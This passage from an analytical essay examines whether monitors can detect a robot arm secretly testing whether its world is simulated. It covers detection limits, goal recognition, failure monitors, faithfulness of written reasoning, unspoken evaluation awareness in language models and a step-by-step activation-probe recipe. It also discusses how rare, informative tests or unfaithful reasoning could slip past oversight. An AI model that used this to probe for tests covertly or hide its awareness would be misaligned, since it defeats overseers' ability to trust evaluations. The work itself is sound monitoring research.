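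A sceptic needn't be too troubled by this, because the observers had advantages that a monitor watching a warehouse arm lacks. The volunteers had no other job to do and no reason to disguise what they were doing, and the observers could compare two clips knowing that one was of each kind.

Two follow-ups are more mixed. In *Learning or doing?* (2024), the same researchers showed 100 observers clips from a set of 216. The volunteers in the clips were trying either to learn the number, shape or size of the objects or to do something with them, such as shuffle them or make them jump. Observers could tell learning from doing, even without being told which specific actions to expect. But in *Learning looks different from doing*, observers who had to name the specific action were more likely to confuse one kind of learning with another than to confuse learning with doing.

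A robot's monitor has difficulty telling reality tests from task work, because weighing a box and testing whether it is real are both learning. The monitor might become quite good at detecting that an arm is exploring but remain poor at identifying the purpose.

### Which actions a task would justify

The claim that a robot could test reality using only justified actions has two possible meanings. It could mean that every push is one that a robot that is only doing its job might sometimes make. This is plausible because simulators go wrong in ordinary contacts such as sliding and bouncing, which are common when handling boxes. Or it could mean that the robot makes the same pushes as it would if it were only doing its job, equally often, in the same order and in the same circumstances.

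Each of the 40 taxi rides on a week's expense claim may look reasonable on its own, but the total still needs explaining.

To conclude that no monitor can beat chance, the sceptic has to show that a robot's whole pattern of behaviour would be the same whether or not it was testing reality. The case for the third premise shows only that each action, taken by itself, could pass as task work. It also concerns what some possible robot could do, and a clumsier robot might be easy to catch even if that one were impossible to catch.

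The sceptic's best reply is to give up the claim about chance and argue that the patterns could be too similar for the difference to be useful in practice. This is a serious objection, but it depends on how similar the patterns are, so it needs numbers to support it.

### What the monitor sees

A monitor often has only movements and outcomes to judge by. The block-pushing policies produced nothing else, and the closed vision-language models showed little or none of their reasoning.

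But this limit comes from how the operators set up their records, not from reality tests themselves. Engineers may also be able to log the robot's estimates of mass and friction, or read its network's internal values.

The level of detail in a record of movement can also affect whether observers recognise what someone is trying to find out. In *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds* (Droop and Bramley, 2022), 110 adults watched recordings of other people moving objects in a simple simulated world. The players were trying to find out either the objects' relative masses or what kind of magnet-like force connected two of them. Observers were better at recognising the search for a force, but they got better at recognising the search for mass when they could also see the fine detail of how players controlled the objects. A log that stores only "pushed box, box moved"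 would omit that detail.

The circumstances of an action can also help show its purpose. Kirsh and Maglio could not tell from a single rotation of a Tetris piece why the player had made it. They compared thousands of moves with what was visible on the screen at the time, and found that the extra rotations occurred when information was scarce.

A sceptic can insist that the monitor have access only to the robot's movements and their outcomes. The fourth premise is then true by assumption, and the conclusion applies only to monitors of that kind.

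### Identical behaviour and similar behaviour

Two conclusions are easily confused here. The strong one is that a testing robot and a working robot have identical distributions of behaviour, so any record is equally probable from either. The weak one is that the distributions overlap heavily. The difference matters, as a small example shows.

Suppose a monitor records just one thing per shift, which is how many times the arm nudges its first box. The percentages are invented.

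| Nudges to the first box | Arm that only works | Arm that also tests reality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 40% |
| Two | 30% | 35% |
| Three | 20% | 25% |

Any record from either arm is ordinary. A monitor that alerts at two or more nudges will flag 60% of the testing arm's shifts (its true-positive rate) and 50% of the working arm's (its false-positive rate), a gap of 10 percentage points. Alerting only at three nudges gives a gap of 5 points, and no other rule gives a gap larger than 10.

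Statisticians call this largest possible gap the total variation distance. For any set of possible records, take the probability that the testing arm produces a record in the set and subtract the probability that the working arm does. The distance is the largest value this difference can reach. Since any detector amounts to a set of records that trigger an alarm,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

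This limit applies to every detector that uses the same records, however sophisticated. If the distributions are identical, the distance between them is zero, and a monitor does no better than chance because any increase in its detection rate brings an equal increase in its false alarm rate.

The distance is often hard to calculate directly for long records, but the KL divergence puts a cap on it. Earlier, the divergence measured how much a push reveals to the robot about its world. Here it measures how much a shift reveals to the monitor about the robot. By a result known as Pinsker's inequality,

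total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2).

In the example, each shift gives the monitor about 0.02 nats. Half of that is 0.01, and the square root is 0.1. So if the operators tolerate false alarms on only 1% of ordinary shifts, the monitor can catch the testing arm on at most 11% of its shifts.

In practice the monitor would do far worse, because the 10-point gap appears only when it flags half of all ordinary shifts. To keep false alarms down to 1%, it can do no better than flag a random one in twenty of the shifts with three nudges, which catches the testing arm 1.25% of the time.

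The sceptic is nearly right about a single shift, but evidence from independent shifts adds up. Fifty shifts give the monitor 1 nat of evidence, which raises the cap on the distance to √0.5, or about 0.71. With 1% false alarms, the monitor could then catch at most 72% of the arms that are testing reality.

That figure is also a ceiling and not a promise. For the nudges in the table, the best possible rule would catch roughly 18% of testing arms after fifty shifts. To catch 90% of them, it would need about 320 shifts. (At 100 shifts the formula gives a cap of 1, so from there on it rules nothing out.)

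If the two distributions were identical, as the strong conclusion holds, the monitor would gain zero nats from fifty shifts or fifty thousand, and could never tell reality tests from task work. Under the weak conclusion, it may only need to observe more shifts.

Watching more shifts may not be enough, however. A batch of slippery boxes could make an ordinary arm nudge more often all week, and then fifty shifts would not be independent pieces of evidence. The monitor also needs an accurate baseline. If it can't tell whether an ordinary working arm uses three nudges on 20% of shifts or 25%, it can't tell whether a small excess comes from testing. The calculation also assumes that the arm keeps testing. An arm that became sure of its answer in the first week would have no reason to continue, so later shifts might add no evidence.

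### The perfectly ordinary robot

A sceptic who still wants to conclude that reality tests cannot be told apart from task work has to imagine a robot arm that runs such tests yet produces exactly the same distribution of records as an arm that only does its task.

If a robot arm nudges a box only when its task requires it, none of the nudges is a reality test, because the arm would have made them all anyway. It might still infer from its readings that the boxes are simulated. But it has taken no extra action to find out, so a monitor that finds no reality tests hasn't missed any.

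If the arm nudges more often than its task requires, or at different moments, the distribution of its records changes, and the monitor could in principle detect that change.

The closer a testing arm comes to being undetectable, the less testing it does beyond ordinary work. What an arm can learn about reality from a record depends on the movements and readings in it. Two arms that produce the same records with the same probabilities therefore have the same evidence available on average, whatever their reasons for moving. This holds only if the record contains everything the arm senses. A monitor whose record is less detailed than the arm's own could miss a real difference.

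This is less reassuring for safety testers than it may sound, because they worry about what the robot can work out, and ordinary work can give it enough evidence. The working arm in the table averages 1.7 nudges per shift. If each nudge gives it 0.02 nats of evidence about whether its surroundings are real, as in the earlier slow-push example, it would be 99% sure of the answer after about 135 shifts of doing its job and thinking about the results.

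The extra nudges would add very little information. The testing arm makes about one more nudge every seven shifts. Over the 320 shifts that the monitor needs to catch it reliably, those extra nudges would yield about 1 nat, compared with about 11 from the nudges that a working arm would have made anyway.

Other actions, such as bouncing an object, could give the arm far better evidence about whether its surroundings are real than a slow push would. The dilemma still applies at the extremes. If objects often bounce during the job, the arm gets this evidence without running a separate test. If they never do, the monitor can notice a bounce without statistics, because it isn't something a working arm does.

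Some actions fall between these extremes because they are informative but the job only occasionally requires them. An arm could learn a lot from one extra action of this kind, and that action would barely change the monitor's counts. The argument is strongest for these actions. It shows that a monitor could miss a rare, informative test, but it doesn't show that all tests are undetectable.

### The same record for different reasons

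The sceptic is right about one remaining case. Two arms could spend a month on the same boxes, making the same nudges and getting the same readings. One arm nudges each box because it needs the weight. The other does so because it expects a simulated box to respond differently from a real one, and would otherwise have skipped the nudge and lifted the box with a cautious grip. By the definition, only the second arm's nudges are reality tests. No monitor could tell which arm was which from the month's records, because the records would be identical.

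The monitor has failed to identify the reason for the acts it saw. The second arm has gained no more evidence than the first, so there was no additional act for the monitor to miss. Kirsh and Maglio had the same difficulty with human players. A player who turns a piece the way it needs to go may also be turning it to see what it is, and they concede that it is often hard to prove which purpose an action served.

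Computer scientists study a closely related problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that scores well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started from observed behaviour and asked which reward functions would make that behaviour the best one possible. They found that there are usually many, always including the function that gives zero for everything, since it makes every behaviour equally good.

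More observation can help if the circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about the best behaviour in one environment doesn't determine the reward. They show that watching an agent in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for a class of problems in which its choices are partly random in a known way. If engineers gave the two arms the weight of every box in advance, the arm that nudged boxes to find their weight would no longer need to, but the other would still have the same reasons to nudge them.

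This works only if the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They treat an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner may be excellent, biased or hopeless. They then suppose that the observer can perfectly predict what the agent will do in every situation.

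Even so, the observer can't work out the reward. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway.

An arm that nudges a box and then lifts it safely might have the goal of lifting boxes safely and be good at planning. It might instead have the goal of wrecking boxes and be so bad at planning that it always picks the worst action for that purpose. Or it might have no goal, only a fixed habit of nudging boxes before lifting them. All three explanations predict the same behavior with every box.

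Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't rule out the incompetent box-wrecker, though most people would dismiss that explanation as needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the wrecker is about as simple as the careful lifter. The fixed habit is among the simplest explanations, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. They also argue, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable tend to be more complicated than these.

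People still judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that nobody could have derived these assumptions from behaviour alone.

A robot's engineers chose its training data and scoring rule, so they have some idea of its planner, an advantage over someone observing people, but they can still get it wrong. The usual methods assume that an agent behaves optimally or makes random mistakes around the optimum, and AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes such assumptions as wrong in most real situations, at least for people. An arm trained by imitation might nudge every box twice only because the person who demonstrated the job did. A monitor that assumed the arm planned efficiently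 would look for a purpose behind the second nudge and could easily find a sinister one.

The result is also less of a problem for a monitor than for the machines that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann. Those machines infer what a person wants and then act on it, so a mistaken reward could lead to terrible decisions. A monitor mostly needs to predict what the robot will do. If two arms behaved identically in every possible situation, including those where they believed nobody was watching, the difference in their reasons would hardly matter to the warehouse.

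Real monitors see the arm handle only some boxes on some shifts, and have to guess what it would do in other situations. Their guess depends on how competent they assume the arm is. If it nudges a box whose weight and friction it has already measured, the nudge could be a mistake by an arm that is bad at its job, but it needs some other explanation if the arm is competent.

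## What a monitor can infer from the robot's behaviour

To pack a box, a robot arm needs to know the box's mass to within about 50 g. The arm can guess the mass from the shipping label to within about 200 g, and each lift measures it with an independent error of about 50 g. The arm lifts the box, puts it down, lifts it four more times and then carries it away. A monitor can't see the arm's reasons in the record, but it can work out whether the last four lifts were useful for the job.

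To do this, the monitor calculates how uncertain a competent arm would be after each lift. If the errors are bell-shaped, the typical error after *n* lifts is

1 / √(1/200² + *n*/50²) grams.

One lift reduces the error from 200 g to 48.5 g, which is just precise enough for the packing job. The second lift reduces it by another 14 g, and the fifth by less than 3 g. After five lifts the error is 22 g, which is more precision than the job can use.

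In an excess-precision test, the monitor compares the precision a robot has gained with the precision its task needs. The result is positive if, for example, an arm keeps lifting an object after it has measured the mass precisely enough for packing. This makes it less likely that the arm was still finding out the mass it needed for packing, but it doesn't show what the extra lifts were for.

### When five lifts are reasonable

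The result depends on what "within about 50 g" means. With a typical error of 48.5 g, the arm's estimate will be wrong by more than 50 g about 30% of the time. If the engineers want it within 50 g 95% of the time, the arm needs four lifts, and only the fifth is surplus.

The arm may also need more precision for some boxes than for others. Suppose the site's rules forbid it to carry more than 3 kg. One lift is enough if it gives an estimate of 1.5 kg. If the estimate is 2.96 kg, there is about a 20% chance that the box is too heavy, but that chance falls below 4% if five lifts give the same estimate. Similarly, *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses* reports that when children shake a box to find out what is inside, how they explore depends on how hard the possibilities are to tell apart.

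If the box slips in the gripper during a lift, the reading might have an error of 200 g instead of 50 g. The arm's estimate of the box's weight would then still be uncertain by 141 g, and a second lift without a slip would reduce that to 47 g.

Sensor drift can also justify extra lifts. A force sensor's zero point may shift as the sensor warms up, so an arm might weigh its empty gripper before each lift and subtract the result. The empty reading has its own error of 50 g, which raises the error of each corrected weighing to about 71 g. One corrected weighing leaves an uncertainty of 67 g, which is too much for the job, so the arm needs a second to reduce it to 48.5 g.

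Shifting contents change a box's balance point but not its mass. If a box of loose bolts tips, the bolts slide to one end and the arm's estimate of the balance point is out of date. The arm may need to lift the box again after every tilt, however many times it has already done so.

A monitor can check some of these explanations against the force readings. Readings from two clean lifts of the same box should differ by about 71 g. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 250 g in fewer than one in 2,000 pairs, so a competent arm that measured such a difference should lift the box a third time. The extra lifts are harder to explain if all five readings agree closely, the camera shows no slip and the arm never weighed its empty gripper.

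Many learned policies don't store an estimate of mass that a monitor could read. The monitor can run its own estimator on the recorded forces, but the result shows how much could have been inferred from them, and the policy may have inferred much less. For example, a policy that keeps only the last fraction of a second of observations would have lost the data from the first lift by the time it made the second. Its repeated lifts would look excessive to a monitor whose estimator uses the whole recording.

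### Irrelevant objects and repeated checks

A monitor can also check whether what a robot touched matters to its task. Suppose the packing arm rubs its finger along the far end of the table, where it never puts anything. The monitor can list plausible values for the friction there and test whether any of them would change how the arm should pack. If none would, the packing job gives the arm no reason to measure that friction.

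The arm may have another job, however. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which are useful for both a frittata and a soufflé. If the arm's next job is to stack trays at the far end of the table, rubbing that end now could save time later. A monitor told only about the current job would raise a false alarm.

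Repetition can be suspicious even when each check is quick and relevant. The arm might measure the friction of the conveyor belt in the morning, get a clear result, and then measure it again every twenty minutes. Under the excess-precision test, every check after the first would be surplus, but only if the friction had stayed the same. A belt can get dusty or wet, and someone can swap a box for another that looks identical. The patrol robot in the nudging experiments approved many more heavy boxes when it relied on old measurements and missed the swaps.

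How much a system explores can also depend on which model it uses. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule. The models could query practice cases to work out the rule, which changed partway through without warning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made an average of 113 distinct queries per episode, about 24 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini-3.8-Flash made 88 and got the best score. After the rule changed, DeepSeek repeated 16 of its earlier queries on average, while Gemma-4-12B repeated almost none.

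These language models made decisions from written data, but a robot's monitor could face the same problem. An engineer who learned what was normal from a model that rarely explores would be very suspicious of a replacement that explores more. The monitor therefore needs a separate baseline for each model, and probably a new one after every major software update.

### What the robot does with the result

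A robot's behaviour after a measurement may reveal more than the measurement itself. Suppose an arm bounces a rubber ball on the table before starting work. If the ball bounces more than expected and the arm then grips other rubber balls more carefully, the task explains the extra care. But the task doesn't explain why the arm would skip a safety check whenever the ball bounces as a simulator would predict.

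To check whether the result of the bounce affects what the arm does later, the monitor compares occasions when the result was different but everything relevant to the task was the same, including the boxes, the instructions and the positions of any people. The result shouldn't affect the arm's later behaviour if the bounce gave it no useful information about its task.

Temperature could cause a false alarm. On a cold morning the rubber ball is stiffer and the grease in the arm's joints is thicker, so the ball bounces differently and the arm moves more slowly. A monitor that doesn't record the temperature could easily conclude that the arm slowed down because the bounce changed.

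In a real warehouse the ball always bounces like a real ball, so the monitor never sees what the arm would do after a simulated bounce. Comparing warehouse records with simulator records doesn't solve this, because the lighting and much else differ too.

Engineers could get around both problems with an experiment in a simulator. They could choose at random whether the ball bounces realistically or with the simulator's usual error, keep everything else the same, and see whether the arm later behaves differently. Because they choose the bounce at random, the temperature can't explain the difference. A clear change in the arm's safety checks would show that the arm uses the bounce for something other than handling balls. It wouldn't show that the arm bounced the ball to get this evidence, since the arm could have noticed the difference in passing.

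### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if reality tests are rare. Suppose that 1 exploratory action in 10,000 is a reality test (an invented rate), and that a detector flags 95% of reality tests and 1% of ordinary exploratory actions. A million exploratory actions would include 100 reality tests, and the detector would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary actions. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be correct.

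Reducing false alarms would help far more than making the detector more sensitive. If the detector flagged only 1 in 10,000 ordinary actions, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all its alarms would be right. Greater sensitivity alone would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100 tests, only about 1% of its alarms would be right.

The engineers might try to reduce false alarms by acting only when two checks raise an alarm together. If an ordinary action has a 1% chance of setting off each check, and the checks are independent, it has a 0.01% chance of setting off both. But a single innocent cause often triggers several checks. For example, a worn gripper pad makes the arm lift boxes repeatedly, and might also make it return to boxes it has already measured.

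The assumed detector is also very good. A detector can reach a 95% detection rate with 1% false alarms only if the total variation distance between the records of the two kinds of action is at least 0.94. In the earlier example of nudges per shift, the distance was 0.10.

An alarm from this detector would still help an engineer decide which actions to review. It raises the chance that an action was a reality test from 0.01% to about 0.94%, which is too low to justify shutting down the robot over one alarm. But if she reviewed only the flagged actions, she would look at about 1% of the recordings and find 95 of the 100 reality tests.

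### What failure monitors can do

Roboticists already build programs that monitor learned policies as they run, but mostly to detect failures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Sentinel, which runs two detectors in parallel.

One of Sentinel's detectors detects erratic behaviour. The policy predicts a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and then predicts again, so consecutive predictions overlap in time. Sentinel samples many possible movements from each prediction, measures how much the samples from consecutive predictions differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon builds up a high total. Engineers set the alarm level so that about 95% of a set of successful runs stay below it.

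The other detector looks for a robot that moves steadily but does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. A vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time elapsed, and judges whether the robot is making progress. This is slow; GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond.

In a simulated task where two robots had to close a box, the detector for erratic behaviour classified 96% of runs correctly. On tasks where the robots tended to fail calmly, it caught only 44% of the failures, and the two detectors together caught 93%. Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, where it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

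With ten successful runs, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. A rate of 10% might be acceptable for detecting stuck robots, which are common, but it would be far too high for detecting something that happens once in 10,000 actions.

The box-closing experiment also shows the danger of treating anything unfamiliar as suspicious. Agia and colleagues tried three detectors that measured how different the robot's surroundings were from those in earlier successful runs. When the boxes had new sizes, all three raised an alarm on every run, including the successful ones. A monitor that flagged every unusual exploratory action might also raise false alarms when a new kind of box arrived.

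*SAFE (2025)* presents a failure detector that works across many tasks. It reads the internal values that a large robot policy computes just before choosing its movements, and a small network turns them into a failure score. The researchers trained this network on runs labelled only by whether they ended in success or failure. In simulation, on tasks it hadn't seen in training, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best rival method and 50% for guessing.

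The researchers also collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real arm, and their detector again did best on unseen tasks. Sentinel's detector for erratic behaviour did no better than chance with one of the simulated policies, but the researchers ran it with 10 sampled predictions, while Agia and colleagues had used 256.

Neither system was built to identify why a robot does something, and neither team tested whether its system could. Both systems would probably classify a run as a success if the arm bounced a ball to find out whether its world was real and then packed the box perfectly, and as a failure if it dropped the box by accident.

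Several successors have the same general aim. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) covers failures in policies adapted to particular tasks, *RoboMonitor* (2026) covers task monitoring with few labelled examples, and *ReAP* (2026) moves from recognising failures to predicting the risk of an action. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *VoxelSBFL* (2026) also concern signs of failure.

Failure monitors could still help by detecting innocent causes of a robot's behaviour. In one run on the real arm, *SAFE* raised its alarm after an object slipped out of the gripper. If the arm then picks the object up again, the slip explains the extra lift, so a monitor looking for reality tests can ignore it.

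Engineers could also borrow the method for setting the alarm level. They would score *M* ordinary runs, for example by counting surplus lifts, and set the level at the highest score. Another ordinary run under the same conditions then has at most a one in *M* + 1 chance of exceeding it. With ten runs, the false alarm rate is at most about 9%, and with fifty it is at most about 2%. To guarantee 0.01%, the engineers would need 9,999 runs, and they would have to start again if a new kind of box changed the robot's ordinary behaviour.

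### Working backwards from actions to goals

Goal recognition comes closer to identifying why a robot acted. A program observes an agent's actions and estimates its goal. In the version that Baker and colleagues call inverse planning, the program works out how an agent would probably behave under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain the observed actions.

Baker and colleagues studied how people infer goals from movement, using animated agents in simple mazes. An agent could stay put or move in any of eight directions, and every step carried a penalty until it reached its goal. In their model, agents usually chose efficient routes but sometimes made mistakes, so a long detour counted as evidence against a goal without ruling it out. In three experiments, people judged the agent's goal while it was moving, judged it afterwards, or predicted its next movements.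 The researchers report that models of this kind closely matched people's judgements.

The same reasoning applies to the arm that lifted a box five times. Suppose an ordinary arm has a 10% chance of making each additional unnecessary lift, and an arm that is testing reality has a 50% chance. The probability of four or more unnecessary lifts is then 0.0001 for the ordinary arm and 0.0625 for the testing arm, a likelihood ratio of 625. If only 1 box in 10,000 is handled by an arm that is testing reality, the chance that this arm is doing so is still only about 6%.

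The chance that the arm is testing reality is lower still if the monitor has overlooked an innocent cause. Suppose 1 box in 100 is slippery, and an ordinary arm handling one also has a 50% chance of making each further lift. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 86, and the chance that the arm is testing reality falls to under 1%, because most ordinary arms that make four surplus lifts are handling slippery boxes. If the monitor can see that this box didn't slip, the ratio returns to 625.

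Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner generalized goal recognition in 2010. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) describes their program's inputs as the agent's initial situation, the actions available to it, the actions it has taken so far, and a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each. The program returns a probability for every goal. Earlier methods often needed a library of known plans to compare with the agent's behaviour, but theirs generates plans with planning software.

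The program can infer only the goals on its list, which is a serious limitation. If the list contains only "pack the box" and "stack the trays", the program will divide all the probability between them, whatever the arm does. An engineer would have to add "find out whether the world is simulated" and specify what an arm with that goal would do. As the earlier comparisons between simulators showed, the arm's behaviour would depend on which simulator errors it expects to find.

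A deeper problem with the maze model is that every agent can see the whole maze. Such an agent has nothing to find out, so if it stopped to look round a corner, the model would have to treat that as a mistake or as part of some other plan. Baker and colleagues sketched a broader version in which agents have limited information, but they left it for later work.

Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, extended goal recognition to agents that want to know something or to affect what others believe. They note that most earlier work had left such goals out. Their program tracks what the observer believes and what the observer thinks the agent believes. In one of their examples, Alice hides a cake in a dark bag on the way to a party, and an observer can work out that she wants the cake to be at the party without her friend knowing.

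Shvo and colleagues also distinguish between a plan that fails because the agent is mistaken and a plan that wouldn't work even if the agent's beliefs were true. If Alice has the wrong address, her trip makes sense once the observer knows about her mistake. Similarly, a robot arm that weighs the same box twice may have lost its first measurement. A monitor that doesn't know this will find the second weighing pointless and may look for a hidden purpose. Shvo and colleagues suggest that an observer that can't make sense of a plan should learn more about what the agent believes, for instance by asking it.

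Their method is the closest of these goal-recognition methods to what a monitor would need, and they tested it on information goals using three existing planning programs. But it represents the world as a set of statements, such as "the cake is at the party", while a robot's record consists of forces and joint angles. Someone would first have to turn that record into statements about what the robot was doing.

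Experiments on people give some idea of how hard it is to tell from behaviour what someone is trying to learn. In *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, observers correctly identified what a player wanted to learn 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 67.2% of attempts to learn about a force between two objects but only 53.4% of attempts to learn about relative mass.

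If a monitor was as accurate as these observers and raised an alarm whenever it judged "force", it would catch 67.2% of the searches for the force and raise a false alarm on 46.6% of the searches for mass. Each alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, which is far too weak to find something rare.

People do better when they only have to recognise exploration. When Croom and colleagues asked observers in an open question why the volunteers were shaking boxes, about 75% mentioned finding something out. But a warehouse monitor would already expect the arm to explore.

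According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the vast majority of methods for recognising plans assume that the agent doesn't know it is being modelled. The accuracy of most goal-recognition programs may therefore not carry over to a robot that knows about its monitor.

### Declaring measurements in advance

Engineers can make the monitor's job easier by deciding when a robot takes measurements. Payload identification on industrial arms already works this way. After someone fits a new tool or load, the arm makes a fixed set of movements, and software estimates the load's mass and centre of mass from the forces or motor currents. The operator knows when the routine starts, which movements it includes and what it is for.

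The routine gives the monitor a starting estimate with a known error. If the routine measures the mass to within 10 g, a later lift that measures it to within 50 g would only reduce the combined error to 9.8 g. The monitor then has a much better reason to ask about the lift than if it had to guess how precisely the mass was already known.

The routine also changes the base rate. Suppose that, of the earlier million exploratory actions, the engineers move 99% of the ordinary ones into declared routines, and all 100 reality tests remain outside. About 10,000 ordinary actions also remain outside. The same detector would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999, and 49% of its alarms would be right instead of 0.9%.

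The movements within the routine need less scrutiny because, like the technician's calibration pushes, they aren't the robot's own choice.

Stopping to measure takes time, however. If a warehouse arm handles 300 different boxes in a shift and measures each for 30 seconds, it will spend two and a half hours measuring. Engineers could save most of that time by using the weights on file, but they can't forbid exploration altogether. In the ASID experiments, a robot with no way to measure a rod never managed to balance it.

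Scheduled measurements also go out of date. A walking robot may measure the friction of a dry floor and step onto a wet patch a minute later. It has to adapt within a step or two, and would fall if it had to wait for permission to measure the floor again.

A reasonable compromise for slower robots could be to declare each measurement just before making it. The patrol robot's rule for nudging boxes already compares the time a nudge takes with the time it is likely to save. The robot could log those figures before each nudge, along with the quantity it is about to measure and the precision it needs. A separate program could check these entries against the site map and the patrol schedule, so the monitor wouldn't have to take the robot's explanation on trust.

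Checking a robot's actions against a declared purpose is much harder when the robot adapts continuously. Requiring a dual controller to measure first and work afterwards would slow the robot and remove the advantage the engineers wanted from dual control. Walking robots with rapid motor adaptation have no separate measuring step to declare. A monitor can learn how such a robot usually walks, but when the robot takes an odd step on a strange floor, the monitor has no declared purpose to compare that step with.

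## What a monitor can infer from the model's reasoning and internal state

When an arm lifts a box for the fifth time, the force readings may show that the lift was unnecessary, but they don't show why the arm lifted the box again. An engineer with access to the model that controls the arm can look for the reason more directly, by reading any reasoning the model writes out before it acts. She can also record the values the network computes as it produces a movement, and change some of them to see whether the arm behaves differently.

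### Reasoning that the model writes down

Written reasoning helps most when a language model directs the robot. Suppose the model writes that the last two force readings match to four decimal places, so it will lift the box again to check whether it is in a simulator. The engineer can then read the purpose of the lift, which she might not have been able to infer from a month of movement records. She might instead read that the box slipped and needs weighing again, and stop worrying about the repeated lift.

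A remark about checking for a simulator is strong evidence, because a model that is only weighing a box has little reason to write one. The absence of such a remark is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how much of what the model notices appears in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned the evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

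If the later answers reflect what the models had noticed at the time, Opus 4.5 mentioned about 88% of the tests it noticed and Opus 4.6 about 5%. Now suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a push was a reality test or ordinary work, and finds nothing about a test in the reasoning. With a robot that mentions 88% of its reality tests, the chance that this push was one falls to 11%. With a robot that mentions 5%, it falls only to 49%. (The comparison is rough, because the institute's question may itself have made Opus 4.6 think of a test.)

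According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

Many robot policies produce no text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies two models with a common design, in which a large network processes the images and the instruction, and a separate module turns the result into movement. That module uses flow matching, which refines random numbers into a movement, much as a diffusion policy does. Neither part produces written reasoning, so the engineer has no written explanation of why the arm pushed slightly harder than usual.

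Engineers can train a robot policy to write its reasoning before it moves, but the text may have little to do with the movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a policy's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. For example, a driving policy might write that a fallen tree blocks its lane and then change lanes. If the reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when someone edits the tree out of the image. It should also turn right if someone replaces a written decision to keep the lane with one to turn right.

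Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted a better path even where an annotator judged that its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. They also point out that a policy can write a perfectly consistent account while computing its action without using the text. A robot could therefore write that it will nudge the box to weigh it, and then do so, even though something else in the network prompted the nudge.

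One way to check whether a robot's movement depends on its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) had a robot policy choose its movement after only some of its written steps, and measured how far that movement was from the one it chose after all of them. A large difference means the movement depended on the missing steps. The difference was notably small when the policy skipped the reasoning entirely. The paper suggests this is because the policy was built on OpenVLA, an earlier policy that had learned to act without writing anything.

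### How an activation classifier works

A model may compute different internal values in a test even when it writes nothing about being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open-weight language models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. A judging model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Yet for all six models, a simple classifier using the internal values at the best layer could tell a random benchmark prompt from a random real user's prompt more than 70% of the time.

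A common recipe for such a classifier needs little more than subtraction. A real layer has thousands of internal values, but two are enough to show the steps:

1. Write pairs of examples that differ only in whether they indicate a test. In one pair, the model is asked whether it knows that it is undergoing an evaluation, and the answer is "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other.
2. Run the examples through the model and average the internal values for each kind. Suppose the test examples average (3, 1) and the deployment examples (1, 1).
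3. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (2, 0), and scale the result to length one, which gives (1, 0). This is the direction in which tests differ from deployment.
4. Score a new prompt by multiplying its internal values by the direction and adding up. A prompt with values (2.6, 5) scores 2.6, and the 5 makes no difference.
5. Choose a cut-off from examples with known answers. If the cut-off is 2, the classifier labels the new prompt a test.

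In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Six sets of examples and 80 layers gave them 480 classifiers to choose from. The one they chose scored a test example above a deployment example 81.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only prompt length reached 58.4%, and one that counted special characters reached 59.8%.

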